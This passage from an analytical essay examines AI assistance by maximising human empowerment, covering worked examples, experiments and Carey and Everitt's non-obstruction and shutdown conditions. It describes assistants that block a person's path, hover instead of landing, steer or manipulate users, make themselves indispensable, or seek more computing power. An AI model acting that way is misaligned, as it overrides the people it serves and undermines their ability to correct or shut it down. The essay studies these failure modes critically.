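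## How far can the average over goals depart from the person's actual goal?

Even if an assistant avoided all of these mistakes and knew exactly how common each human goal is, the best choice on average could still be bad for the person it is helping, as college was for the person who wanted to live near their mother. This is the second main objection to the argument for empowerment.

Someone wants to take an evening class, and their assistant can afford only one of two passes. Pass A is for a college that teaches nine subjects, not including pottery. Pass B is for a studio that teaches only pottery. People are equally likely to want any of the ten subjects, and the assistant knows this. A pass is worth 1 to someone if it covers the subject they want, and 0 if it doesn't.

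| Person's goal | Weight | Pass A | Pass B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the nine college subjects | 0.9 in total | 1 | 0 |
| Pottery | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Pass A is better for most goals and far better on average. It also gives more power, at 3.2 bits of channel-capacity empowerment compared with none for B. But someone who wants to learn pottery gets nothing from A and everything they want from B.

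The objection that human goals are unlike goals drawn at random was about assistants that use the wrong weights. Here the weights are right, so if the assistant bought passes for a thousand people, about a hundred would want pottery, as it expected. Better statistics about people in general wouldn't change its choice.

### How much can one goal lose?

Suppose the assistant chooses option A over option B because A's average score over the possible goals is at least as high as B's. Each option is scored from 0 to 1 on how well it serves each goal, and the person's actual goal has weight p in the average. Let v(A) and v(B) be the options' scores on the actual goal, and let a and b be their average scores on the other goals.

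1. A has at least as good an overall average, so p × v(A) + (1 − p) × a ≥ p × v(B) + (1 − p) × b.
2. Rearranging gives v(B) − v(A) ≤ ((1 − p) / p) × (a − b).
3. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a − b is at most 1. The loss to the actual goal, v(B) − v(A), is therefore at most (1 − p) / p.

The loss can't exceed 1 either, whatever p is.

| Weight on the actual goal | Most that goal can lose |
|---|---|
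| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

These limits cannot be tighter. Suppose 80% of people want pottery, and the college adds a pottery class that is worth 0.75 to them. Pass A then averages 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, the same as the studio. If the college's class were slightly better, the assistant would choose A, and the potter would lose almost 0.25.

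The bound rules out the person losing everything only if p is above 1/2. At most one goal can have a weight above 1/2, so any goal distribution leaves every other goal unprotected. Grouping goals relaxes this limit a little. If sculptors and potters would gain or lose exactly the same amount from the choice between A and B, their weights can be added together and the bound applies to the total. An assistant therefore needs to be confident only about which group the person's goal belongs to.

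Heitzig and Potham's measure can give less weight to a neglected goal than a plain average does. Under one of their axioms, a person gains power when capability moves from a goal they are less likely to attain to one they are more likely to attain. They reason that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes seems more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses.

Suppose there is a third pass, C, for a popular centre that teaches all ten subjects and has room for 94% of applicants. C averages 0.94, which is higher than A's 0.9. But with ζ = 2 the measure adds up squares, which gives 10 × 0.94² = 8.84 for C and 9 for A. A robot that maximised this measure would buy A, leaving the potter with no chance of a place in order to spare the other nine a 6% risk of being turned away.

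### What happened in the experiments

Du and colleagues ran the best-known early tests of assistance through empowerment. They trained assistants by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward was

R = R_original + c × (the human's empowerment),

where R_original covers anything else the assistant should care about, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

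One simulation boxed a person in with four blocks, and a second used two blocks to trap the person in a corner. In the second, the assistant that raised empowerment freed the person in all 100 trials, and the person reached their goal in 5.24 steps on average, compared with 4.1 with an assistant that knew the goal. An assistant that had to infer the goal from a list that left it out succeeded in 92% of trials.

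In both grids, the only harm from maximising empowerment was that it delayed the person. Clearing a path out helps the person reach almost any square they might want to, so maximising the average over goals conflicts little with serving their actual goal.

The test with real people used the spacecraft-landing game *Lunar Lander*, in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags and a copilot can override the controls. The craft can be anywhere on the screen, so counting end positions, as in the grids, makes no sense. The researchers instead used a rougher measure, simulating ten random continuations from each state and calculating how widely the craft's final positions were spread.

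The copilot wasn't fully goal-agnostic, because it got a reward for landing at the flags. It couldn't see them and had to rely on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs. The experiment therefore tested whether *adding* empowerment to that reward would help, starting with simulated pilots designed to fly badly.

| Simulated pilot | Lands alone | With ordinary copilot | With empowerment added |
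|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Usually repeats its last action | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes the wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Only steers sideways | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each kind of copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the one that also valued empowerment. They agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also tended to feel more in control with it, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest that this was because the second copilot kept the craft slow and stable but left them with less control over the side thrusters.

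The method did badly when Myers and colleagues retested it in harder settings in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. In grids with more blocks, it did worse than an assistant acting at random. In a cooperative cooking game set in a cramped kitchen, it scored 5 points, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 91 for their own method, which is based on effective empowerment. This looks more like a failure of the rough measure than of the general idea. Final positions can be widely spread because the person has control or because events are unpredictable, and the rough measure doesn't separate the two cases.

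### Was the hovering lander just badly tuned?

The most discussed result is that the copilot hovered instead of letting players land when c was too high. Du and colleagues tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001.

In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Stephen Zhao cited this as evidence that empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell replied that the problem was only the settings, since nearly every machine-learning system fails at some settings and this one worked at others. He added that the game was too short to fairly test an argument that depends on long horizons. Zhao was not persuaded, because as he understood it, empowerment was appealing because an AI could safely maximise it, and here more of it had made things worse.

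Cannell is correct that the right setting fixed the problem. But the researchers found that setting by counting successful landings, so they had to know that the pilots wanted to land. Suppose landing earns the copilot 100 points, and hovering until time runs out earns it 200 more units of empowerment than landing. The copilot will land only if c is below 0.5. Someone who didn't know how much landing mattered to the pilots couldn't tell what c should be. The result supports using empowerment as one part of an objective, as Du and colleagues did, and counts against the claim that an AI can ignore what people want.

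Heitzig and Potham take a middle position, in which the robot maximises power only "softly" by usually, but not always, taking the most empowering action. They expect their measure to miss subtle aspects of power, and full maximisation could push those aspects into an undesirable state. In their formula, an action worth one bit more is 2^β times as likely, where β here is the robot's degree of maximisation. If hovering were worth one bit more than landing, a robot with β = 1 would hover two-thirds of the time, and one with β = 5 would hover 97% of the time. A softer robot makes this mistake less often, but it still hovers more often than it lands.

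In one way, hovering is worse than buying the wrong pass. Nine of the ten possible students gained from pass A, but no pilot gained from hovering, because all of them wanted to land somewhere. A copilot that maximised the average over landing sites would have landed. This one maximised the number of places the craft *could* still go, which it could do without ever landing.

Another reader of Cannell's essay described an extreme case. An AI puts someone in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action makes a difference, so the person has enormous channel-capacity empowerment, but they have no idea how to get anything they want. The (1 − p) / p bound applies only to an assistant that chooses the best average over goals, so it doesn't cover such cases.

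### Is the best average still the rational choice?

A defender can accept the arithmetic and say that the assistant did nothing wrong. If it can't tell which class someone wants, buying pass B would be unreasonable, because pass A has a 90% chance of being the right one and pass B has a 10% chance.

This is the standard view of choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 if it stays dry. Taking it is worth 5 on average and leaving it is worth 4, so the walker should take it. If it then stays dry, they will be 5 points worse off than if they had left it, but they still chose sensibly.

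The defence seems right about the assistant, but it justifies only the assistant's choice. It doesn't show that more power serves the person whatever they want. Cannell describes empowerment as ending up "close to the median of all egocentric utility functions", but Pass A is useless to the potter even though it is perfect for the median student.

The umbrella example also differs from the evening class in who is uncertain. The walker doesn't know whether it will rain, but the potter knows that they want to learn pottery, and only the assistant is unsure. For the potter, A is a certain loss, so they have no reason to accept it as a good bet. The defence is much stronger when the person is uncertain too, as when parents save for a child who is too young to have any plans.

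Even a rational assistant might not choose the option with the best average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory, but among several challenges to it lists two that matter here, risk aversion and imprecise probabilities.

Suppose a fourth pass, D, gives everyone a class in the subject they want, but in a crowded room, so it is worth only 0.8. D has a lower average than A, but it guarantees everyone 0.8, so a cautious assistant could reasonably prefer it. The probabilities may also be imprecise. An assistant that has never met anyone like its user may know only that the chance they want pottery is between 5% and 60%. A is better than B if the chance is below 50% and worse if it is above, so comparing averages no longer settles which to choose. Weighting every goal equally would settle it, but would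 assume knowledge the assistant doesn't have.

Averaging also requires a common scale. If the person who wants pottery values it ten times as much as each of the others values their own subject, B's average rises to 1, above A's 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when utilities measure each person's preferences, ten points for Alice need not equal ten for Bob. The same problem arises in comparing the different goals that one person might have.

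Heitzig and Potham score only how attainable each goal is. This stops any one goal from dominating the total, but a potter who cares ten times as much about a goal gets no extra weight.

### Do the gains and losses even out?

A defender can also point out that assistants make many decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes arguments of this kind, in which maximising expected utility is justified because it is a good policy in the long run.

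Whether this helps the person depends on whether their goals change from one decision to the next. Suppose an assistant makes 100 decisions for each person, each with the same odds as the choice of pass. People then get what they want 90 times on average, whether or not their goals change. If every decision involves a new, independent goal, nearly everyone gets what they want about 90 times, and hardly anyone gets it fewer than 80 times. But if each person keeps the same goal throughout, nine-tenths of people get what they want all 100 times and the other tenth never do.

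Real goals fall somewhere between these extremes, but unusual ones often persist. Someone who wants a quiet life will repeatedly have to choose between quiet and opportunity, in jobs, homes and friendships. An assistant that assumes they have average goals might nudge them towards opportunity every time. Some decisions, such as whether to sell the family farm, are made only once, so the assistant's errors can't average out over later choices.

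Even if gains and losses even out over many people, with nine students gaining for every potter who loses, the students' classes don't compensate the potter. This is a familiar objection to utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's benefits and burdens. Steuwer (2021) explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that critics accuse utilitarianism of treating those benefits and burdens as if they all belonged to a single being, and so of ignoring the separateness of persons.

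One answer is to judge the assistant's policy by each person's prospects in advance. If everyone had a 90% chance of gaining from it, perhaps nobody could complain afterwards. Contractualists, who ask whether one can justify a principle to each person it affects, disagree about this. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that judging risks by each person's expected value beforehand has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge by actual outcomes instead. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that a policy must be justifiable to actual individuals, so people who definitely exist take priority over merely possible ones.

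That priority seems to apply especially clearly to an assistant with one user. Only the user exists, since the nine students who would have gained from pass A are just other people the user might have been. And if the potter wanted to learn pottery all along, they never had a 90% chance of gaining from that pass.

### How often do the options conflict?

The defender's best reply is probably that the evening class is an unusually harsh case. Step 2 of the derivation shows that choosing by the average can set back the actual goal a lot only if it helps the other goals enough to outweigh that loss. If A serves each of the other nine goals only 0.01 better than B does, the potter can lose at most 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. When an assistant explains a form or fixes a broken lamp, it sets back hardly any goal.

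The number of possible goals also matters. With a thousand equally likely goals, the same advantage of 0.01 on each of 999 goals could outweigh the complete loss of the remaining one, because 999 × 0.01 is about 10.

The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* is a good example of help with little conflict. It learns to write only the predictable parts of a program. It is trained on the longest stretch of a human's code whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. If the threshold were 1/2 and each symbol were 95% predictable, it would write 13 symbols and stop. Programmers can reject whatever they don't want, so a wrong guess does little harm.

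In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. This is evidence that assistants can empower people without greatly setting back anyone's goals. But the assistant only finishes what someone was probably going to write anyway, so it rarely has to trade one goal against another.

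An assistant that maximises average power has no reason to limit itself to help of this kind. Suppose someone has a 0.5 probability of attaining each of ten goals. The assistant can do a small favour that raises all ten probabilities to 0.52, or make an irreversible change that raises nine to 0.7 and lowers the tenth to 0. A maximiser would choose the change because its average is higher, 0.63 against 0.52. The more options an assistant has, the more likely it is to find a trade like this.

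Heitzig and Potham mention that power could be used as a constraint, for instance by requiring that it never fall. But that wouldn't prevent the trade, which raises the person's individual power from 1.3 to 2.1 bits. To prevent it, a rule would have to protect each goal separately. An assistant that followed such a rule strictly could hardly buy anyone a pass, because the money would no longer be available for anything else.

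## Does a long horizon, or leaving the last choice to the person, close the gap?

An assistant that maximises average power will sometimes trade away the one thing a person wants. Cannell replies that such conflicts mostly come from short horizons, and that if the AI plans far enough ahead, raising someone's power and furthering their goal amount to the same thing. A simpler defence is that the AI only supplies means, and the person decides what to do with them.

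### Cannell's claim about long horizons

Power is a proxy that the AI maximises in place of what the person wants. Optimising a proxy hard tends to make it fail. If inspectors look only at exam results, a school may teach little but exam technique, and good results stop being a sign of a good education. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that power is an exception, because the best long-term plans converge on the same path, and power measures progress along it.

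He gives a formula for this in the comments. Writing γ for the discount factor, it is

lim (γ→1) f(Σ γᵗ P(wₜ)) ≈ f(Σ γᵗ V(wₜ)).

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V(wₜ) is how much the person values that state, and P(wₜ) is how much power they have in it. The planner, f, picks the course of events with the highest discounted total. The formula means that when the future counts almost as much as the present, a planner that adds up power picks nearly the same future as one that adds up what the person values. Cannell says this holds for a wide class of value functions and for horizons that seem to include human ones. He accepts that it fails for someone who wants to die.

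A long horizon does help. A chess player and a dancer will spend a free evening differently, but if they are planning the next forty years, both will want good health, some savings and an education. Cannell makes a similar point about the copilot that hovered instead of landing. A craft that never lands eventually runs out of fuel and crashes, so over a long enough period, landing also keeps the pilot's options open.

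### Where the paths divide

The formula can't hold for both of two goals that need different futures, because V appears only on the right-hand side, so the left-hand side gives the same plan whatever the person wants. If one goal's best plan ends in Chile and another's ends in Japan, a single plan can't match both.

Suppose a carpenter can stay at home or emigrate permanently to either of two countries. Emigrating takes a year of paperwork, and that year is worth 0 to her. A year at home is worth 0.8, a year in the country she prefers is worth 1, and a year in the other country is worth 0. The table shows her discounted totals.

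| Discount factor | Stay at home | Paperwork, then preferred country | Paperwork, then other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 99 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, she should stay at home whichever country she prefers. With 0.9 or 0.99, she should do the paperwork, and so should a carpenter with the opposite preference. A longer horizon also increases the amount of paperwork that would be worthwhile for both of them, from up to two years at 0.9 to up to 22 at 0.99. But they should still go to different countries afterwards, and the loss from going to the wrong one rises from 9 to 99.

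Cannell likewise expects selfish and altruistic AI systems to follow very similar plans at first and to diverge later, at a point that depends on their horizons. The same seems to be true of people with different goals.

An assistant that only added up the carpenter's power would prefer that she go to neither country. Once she has her papers, she has three options, or 1.58 bits of power, for as long as she stays at home. If we ignore the smaller choices in her life, she has no options left after she emigrates. So the plan that gives her the most power is to get the papers and never use them. At a discount factor of 0.99, that plan is worth 79.2 to her, slightly less than if she had never got the papers.

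Cannell could reply that few real choices are so final, and a long horizon does help with choices that people can reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. So an assistant with a long horizon would have little reason to favour someone going to the theatre tonight over staying in. It could still have a strong reason to favour one option in an irreversible choice, such as whether to have a child, and people's goals often differ most on these choices.

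Cannell's formula doesn't follow from Turner and colleagues' result that, over a long horizon, agents tend to end up where there are more places to stay. The result doesn't determine which of those places is best, or how to get there. One corollary even counts against the formula. If an agent could settle in any of three or more places, then whichever place you pick, most goals are better served by settling somewhere else. Under most reward functions it is better to keep Pac-Man alive, but the best corner to take him to depends on the reward function.

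The choice of power measure matters too. Cannell's formula requires only that some suitable power function exists, but channel-capacity empowerment may not be one. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which it keeps changing depending on whether one looks an odd or even number of steps ahead, so it has no long-run value for anything to converge to.

### The saving problem

In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that only wants someone to be powerful would not want them to do anything with that power, because they might use it up. Byrnes agreed, and added that such an AI would want him to *want* to accumulate resources without spending them.

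Suppose someone has £1,000 in savings, which doubles every decade. After five decades they have £32,000. A £100 dinner today would leave them £3,200 poorer by then, so an assistant that measures their options by their wealth will oppose it. In fifty years the assistant will also oppose spending the £32,000, because waiting another decade would turn it into £64,000, and the same reasoning rules out spending at every later date.

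The person may agree with the assistant for a long time. If they are patient, they may well prefer £200 worth of dinners in ten years to £100 worth today. But waiting is good for them only because they will eventually spend the money, and the assistant gives no weight to spending it.

Cannell accepts that long-term planning favours saving over spending, but replies, among other things, that much spending converts one kind of power into another. Dinner with friends costs money but strengthens friendships, which are also useful. This seems right, though the assistant would still need to know how much money a stronger friendship is worth. Cannell also allows for real exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten at home alone.

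He also suggests giving the AI the same discount rate as the person, which would help with some decisions. If someone discounts each decade by a factor of 0.4, an assistant that did the same would value £2,000 in ten years at only £800 today, so it wouldn't lock £1,000 away for a decade. But matching the discount rate changes only how soon the assistant wants the person to have options. It would object less to the dinner, because it would care less about the lost savings, but it would still see no benefit in the dinner itself. Cannell notes that too much discounting makes the plans diverge again. The formula works only if γ is near 1, so an assistant that matches an impatient person loses the convergence that was supposed to make power a safe target.

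His remaining suggestion is to use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. An AI that had learned that people enjoy dinner could then approve of it. Zhao pointed out that someone has to decide when the long term begins. A cutoff that is too early makes the AI short-sighted, and one that is too late makes it hoard. A fixed date would create odd cases on either side.

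Another difficulty is that many of the things people care about most are long-term. The assistant might learn from the carpenter's short-term values how much she dislikes paperwork, but whether she spends the rest of her life in Chile or Japan is a long-term question, which Cannell leaves to empowerment.

### Supplying means and steering choices

Leaving the last choice to the person works much better in the carpenter's case. The assistant does only the paperwork, so the carpenter can still stay at home and can now move to whichever country she prefers. Her options are therefore nested, and the assistant doesn't need to know which one she prefers. At a discount factor of 0.99, she gets at least 99 whichever country it is.

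This depends on the assistant only *supplying means*, or adding to what a person can do. An assistant can also *block* a choice by making it impossible, or *steer* the person by changing what they are likely to choose while leaving every option available. An assistant that gets the carpenter her papers and then talks her out of leaving has both supplied means and steered her.

Cannell argues that an AI that truly sought to empower someone would also give them power over itself. This is a good answer in one respect. If the assistant would stop the carpenter from boarding the plane, Chile isn't really one of her options, and an accurate measure of her power would exclude it. An assistant maximising that measure would therefore have a reason not to block her. But she keeps her 1.58 bits only as long as she doesn't leave, so it would also have a reason to persuade her to stay.

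Cannell thinks that an AI would have no reason to change a person's long-term values, and that it could make them richer more easily by earning the money itself than by changing their mind. But he allows that it might want to change their discount rate to match its own. That would be a large change for the person who wants dinner, who would then always want to wait.

Another commenter, JenniferRM, asked what such an AI would do if she decided, after five hundred full years, that she wanted to end her life. Cannell replied that an AI that cared only about her empowerment would never want her to give up, but that by then she might be so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered. She answered that if she had to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something she might validly want, then the proposal had failed. This seems right, because the assistant hasn't left the last choice to the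 person if they have it only when they are strong enough to take it.

### Opening a door and blocking a corridor

The experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues include good examples of both supplying means and blocking. In one, an assistant receives three kinds of resource at each step and shares them between two "consumers". Each consumer wants only two of the three kinds, and the assistant doesn't know which two. When it handed out resources at random, consumers failed to get what they wanted about 34% of the time. When it tried to maximise their choice, they failed 7% to 8% of the time, about as often as with an assistant trained on their actual preferences.

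The same method gave mixed results in small grids, depending on how many steps ahead the assistant looked when it estimated the leader's choice of squares, and on a discount factor that set how much the leader's later choice counted. In the grid with the switch-operated door, the assistant learned to hold the door open if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future, but otherwise it did nothing useful.

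In another grid, the door was always open and the leader's only goal, an apple, lay at the end of a narrow corridor. The leader could get the apple alone, so the assistant only had to keep out of the way. With a high discount factor, the assistant did so when its look-ahead was long, but when its look-ahead was short, it blocked the entrance to the corridor. A leader in the corridor could reach few squares in the next step or two, so keeping the leader out raised its measured choice while preventing it from getting the apple.

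Cannell cites this as a case where a longer horizon solved the problem. It probably worked because the leader could walk back out. The longest look-ahead, twelve steps, was effectively unlimited in a grid of that size, so entering the corridor no longer seemed to reduce the leader's options. If the corridor had locked behind the leader, a long look-ahead would have made the loss of options look larger, giving the assistant more reason to block the way.

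A longer look-ahead didn't help every method, either. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method with look-aheads of one to twelve steps. The assistant opened the door only with two to five steps and kept clear of the corridor only with one or two, so it passed both tests only with two. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect the reason is that the method's rough measure mixes the assistant's own empowerment with the leader's.

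For larger environments, they used a simpler measure called immediate choice, which is how unpredictable the leader's next move is. A leader equally likely to make any of four moves has two bits of immediate choice, and one certain to make a particular move has none. In a game of tag, assistants trained on this measure protected the leader from its pursuers better than assistants trained on the leader's own reward, perhaps because the measure gave them feedback at every step. But applying it to people is worrying, because someone who has made up their mind has no immediate choice, so an assistant that maximised it would have a reason to keep them undecided.

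Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend a long look-ahead and a high discount factor, and also suggest adding a constraint to the objective.

### A rule that protects the last choice

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses a suitable constraint that Turner had proposed and called "non-obstruction". An assistant is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, *for every goal in the set*, a person who had that goal and acted accordingly could expect to do at least as well with the assistant running as with it shut down. This differs from maximising an average because gains for nine goals can't make up for a loss to the tenth.

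The assistant in the corridor breaks this rule, because the leader would have reached the apple without it. Doing the carpenter's paperwork satisfies the rule. Talking her out of leaving afterwards is harder to judge, because if she would never have got the papers by herself, she ends up no worse off than if the assistant had never run. To catch this kind of steering, we have to apply the rule again at every step, which Carey and Everitt's framework allows. The assistant would then break the rule, because once she has the papers, she would do better if someone switched it off.

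Carey and Everitt prove that being non-obstructive comes down to two conditions:

- **Obedience:** the assistant always shuts down when the person tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** the assistant behaves in such a way that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to do better without it.

An assistant meets both conditions exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's goals and behaviour that leaves them vigilant. So the person needs both an off switch and the ability to use it at the right time, which they may lack if the assistant has misled them.

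An AI that acts on what a person values now can still leave her worse off if her values change. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and does the opposite of what she asks, but it works out whether she really values the conversation and acts on that. She benefits as long as the conversation is what matters to her, but if she came to care about being obeyed, she would be better off with the chatbot shut down.

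Non-obstruction also has a loophole, because an assistant could make itself indispensable. If it held the only keys to someone's flat and bank account, shutting it down would be a disaster whatever their goals, so leaving it on would always look better. Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, caution, which requires that the person can expect no harm if the assistant shuts down. All three conditions together still allow some steering. An assistant might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were better off overall with it running.

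In Carey and Everitt's proposed algorithm, the assistant maximises a reward *subject to* these three conditions. The reward could be human power, but the conditions would still have to be imposed separately. When the assistant blocked the corridor, it was doing what its reward favoured. A better measure of power would have prevented that mistake, but even an accurate one would give an assistant a reason to talk the carpenter out of leaving.

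The conditions also bring back some of the difficulty that empowerment was meant to avoid. Vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person by their own standards. Carey and Everitt point out that anyone who knew this exactly could build a machine to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as training the assistant to prefer actions whose effects are small or reversible. Obedience doesn't depend on the person's values, but someone has to define what counts as shutting down, which isn't obvious for a system that runs an electricity grid or has passed its work on to other systems.

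An assistant that never obstructs a person still has to decide which means to supply. Suppose the carpenter must learn a country's language before she can move there, and her assistant has time to teach her Spanish or Japanese, but not both. If the lessons take nothing away from her, teaching either language satisfies the rule, because she is no worse off than she would be without them. But if she wants to live in Japan, only the Japanese lessons help her.

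## Can partial knowledge of people's goals repair the argument?

An assistant that can teach the carpenter only one language will usually know something about her. If she has a Japanese penfriend and has never mentioned Chile, it should probably teach her Japanese, but a goal-agnostic assistant has to ignore the penfriend. The obvious repair is to let the assistant use what it knows about her goal and keep increasing her power where it is unsure.

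### Weighting goals by belief

Heitzig and Potham suggest exploring a middle ground between assistance games, in which an AI learns a person's goal from their behaviour, and their own goal-agnostic robot. The robot would start out ignorant, update its beliefs as it watched the person, and replace the equal sum over goals with an average under those beliefs. Their measure of individual power would become

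I = log₂ Σ p(g) × C(g)^ζ,

where p(g) is the robot's current probability that the person has goal g, and C(g) is how well the person would do at attaining it.

If every goal has the same probability, this measure ranks situations exactly as the old one does, so the result is pure empowerment. If the robot is certain of one goal, the other terms vanish and the formula becomes ζ log₂ C(g). The robot then favours whatever most helps with that goal, which is ordinary assistance.

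Between these ends, the value of ζ matters. Ignoring delay, the sum is the chance that the person gets what they want if ζ = 1, but not if ζ = 2. Suppose someone is equally likely to want either of two jobs. One course guarantees the first job and rules out the second, and another gives a 60% chance of whichever they want. The first course gives them only a 50% chance of getting the job they want, but with ζ = 2 the robot would choose it, because its sum is 0.5 and the second course's is 0.6², or 0.36.

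The robot needs little extra to form these beliefs. It already has a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, and it can use Bayes' rule with that model to infer people's goals from their behaviour. But an error in the model can now do harm in two ways, by making the robot misjudge what a person could attain and what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly note that their results describe a modelled human and apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

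### How much evidence changes the choice?

In the earlier example of ten equally likely evening classes, pass A covers nine subjects and pass B covers only pottery, so the odds that the person wants pottery start at 1 to 9. Suppose the assistant then sees evidence, such as a search for second-hand kilns, that is r times as likely if the person wants pottery as if they want another subject. By Bayes' rule, the odds become r to 9, and pass B is the better choice once r is above 9.

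| Strength of the evidence for pottery | Probability of pottery | Better pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | A |
| 5 to 1 | 0.36 | A |
| 9 to 1 | 0.50 | Equal |
| 20 to 1 | 0.69 | B |
| 100 to 1 | 0.92 | B |

This is encouraging, because three independent clues of 3 to 1 combine to give 27 to 1, well above 9 to 1. But clues are often not independent. If the person visits a pottery shop five times and each visit counts as 3 to 1, the odds rise by a factor of 243 and the probability of pottery reaches 96%. If they went five times because they were looking for one wedding present, the visits together may count as no more than a single clue, which leaves the probability at 25%. An assistant that treated those visits as independent would confidently buy the wrong pass.

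Leaving a goal off the assistant's list is a worse problem, because that goal then has zero probability and no evidence can raise it. This caused the failure in Du and colleagues' grid when the true goal was missing. One remedy is to keep some probability on every goal. Heitzig and Potham mention adjusting the rates at which the robot learns *and unlearns*. For example, after each update the robot could multiply each goal's probability by 0.9 and spread the remaining 10% evenly across all the goals. With ten goals, each would then stay between 1% and 91%. Spreading 100% each time would return the robot to pure empowerment.

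Some irreversible choices need much more evidence than the evening class does. The couple in the earlier example could have a child or visit any of ten holiday destinations, but they could manage only three of the destinations with a baby. Let w be the probability that they want the child, with the rest spread evenly over the destinations, and suppose that each goal they can attain is a year away. With ζ = 2, the sum in the formula is γ² before the birth and w + 0.3(1 − w)γ² after it. If γ is 0.9, having the child raises their power only if the assistant is more than 75% sure that they want it. If γ is 0.99, the assistant has to be more than 97% sure. A year's delay reduces the value of a goal less when γ is higher, so the repair is harder here for an assistant with a long horizon.

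### Letting the person supply the evidence

Asking is often the simplest way to find out what someone wants, and even a robot with no beliefs about people's goals can have a reason to ask. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that labels several buttons with plans and commits to carrying out whichever plan the person picks. With one button for each pass, the person can attain any of the ten goals. This gives them log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of power, compared with 3.17 if the robot just buys pass A.

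The robot also has to allow for mistakes. If people press the wrong button 10% of the time, the sum over goals is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. Pass A gives 9, so the robot would stop asking and buy A. Asking for confirmation solves this. Suppose people also answer the confirmation question wrongly 10% of the time, and the robot starts again whenever they don't confirm. Each round then ends in the right choice 81% of the time and the wrong one 1% of the time, so the person eventually gets the right pass about 99% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, Heitzig and Potham find that one confirmation is best, and it brings the sum back up to about 9.3.

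Asking the person seems the best repair where it is possible, because the person's goal decides the outcome and the robot never has to guess it. But questions interrupt people and can become a burden, as *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* points out. A robot with thousands of possible plans also has to decide which few to put on the buttons. Heitzig and Potham suggest sorting the possible goals into groups and offering the best plan for each group, but this method again depends on the list of goals.

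### Weighting by what people already do

Effective empowerment uses a person's behaviour in place of beliefs about their goals, so a board of switches they never touch doesn't increase it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al.) argues that this approach empowers people to reach the states they want rather than every state.

But how much someone's actions vary is a poor guide to what matters to them. Someone who alternates between tea and coffee has one bit of effective empowerment over their morning drink, someone who has tea nine days out of ten has 0.47 bits, and someone who always has tea has none. An assistant guided by this measure would therefore have no reason to mend the last person's kettle. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people who pursue a goal rationally tend to act predictably, while maximising this kind of information requires randomness.

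People's behaviour also reflects what they can do now. For the disabled man in Sen's example, a ramp would add nothing to his effective empowerment until he began to use it.

During training, Myers and colleagues' assistant learns to predict the distant future both with and without knowing the person's latest action. The difference between the two predictions shows how much that action mattered, and the assistant gets a reward for increasing that difference.

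They tested the method in Du and colleagues' grid with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, Du and colleagues' method learned faster and ended up performing as well as the new one. With more blocks, the new method did clearly better than Du and colleagues' method and two others that inferred the person's goal or reward. They then tested it in three kitchens in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a cook.

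| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant learned to follow the cook's lead. In one case, it waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

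These results show that the method can work without a model of goals, but they are weak evidence that inferring goals is a mistake. Reward inference did about as well as random behaviour in two kitchens and far worse in the third, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The game's goal is also simple enough that one could tell it to the assistant directly. Every person in these experiments was simulated. The cook was a program trained to imitate recorded play, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently.

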